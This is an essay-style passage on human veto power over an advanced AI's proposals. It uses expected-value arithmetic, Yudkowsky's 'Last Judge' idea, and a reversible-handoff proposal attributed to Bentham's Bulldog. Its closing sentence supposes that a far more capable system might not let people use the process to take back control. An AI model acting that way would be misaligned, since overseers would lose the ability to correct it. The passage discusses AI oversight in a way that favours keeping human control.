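Suppose a good proposal is worth 1, a catastrophic one is worth −20, and people would veto half the good proposals and 80 per cent of the catastrophic ones. If 10 per cent of proposals are catastrophic, following all of them is worth an average of −1.1 per proposal, and following only those that people don't veto is worth 0.05. If only 1 per cent are catastrophic, following all of them is worth 0.79, but only about 0.46 with the veto. With these figures, people should keep the veto until they are confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of the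 system's proposals are catastrophic.

Yudkowsky considered giving one person, the Last Judge, a single chance to look at the outcome of his proposal and approve or reject it. He doubted that even a careful judge would always choose correctly, and admitted that he would get some of the hard cases wrong. As Arbital notes, ancient Greeks in this role might have rejected a good future because it had no glorious deaths in battle. But if nobody looked, a fault in the extrapolation could destroy everything. Yudkowsky also thought that programmers should have only about three attempts, because if they kept rejecting outcomes until they found one they liked, they would be choosing the future themselves.

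Bentham's Bulldog wants an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process for people to take back control. They could then veto the arrangement as a whole without judging every decision. This would protect them only if they could recognise that something had gone wrong, and if the far more capable system still let them use the process.
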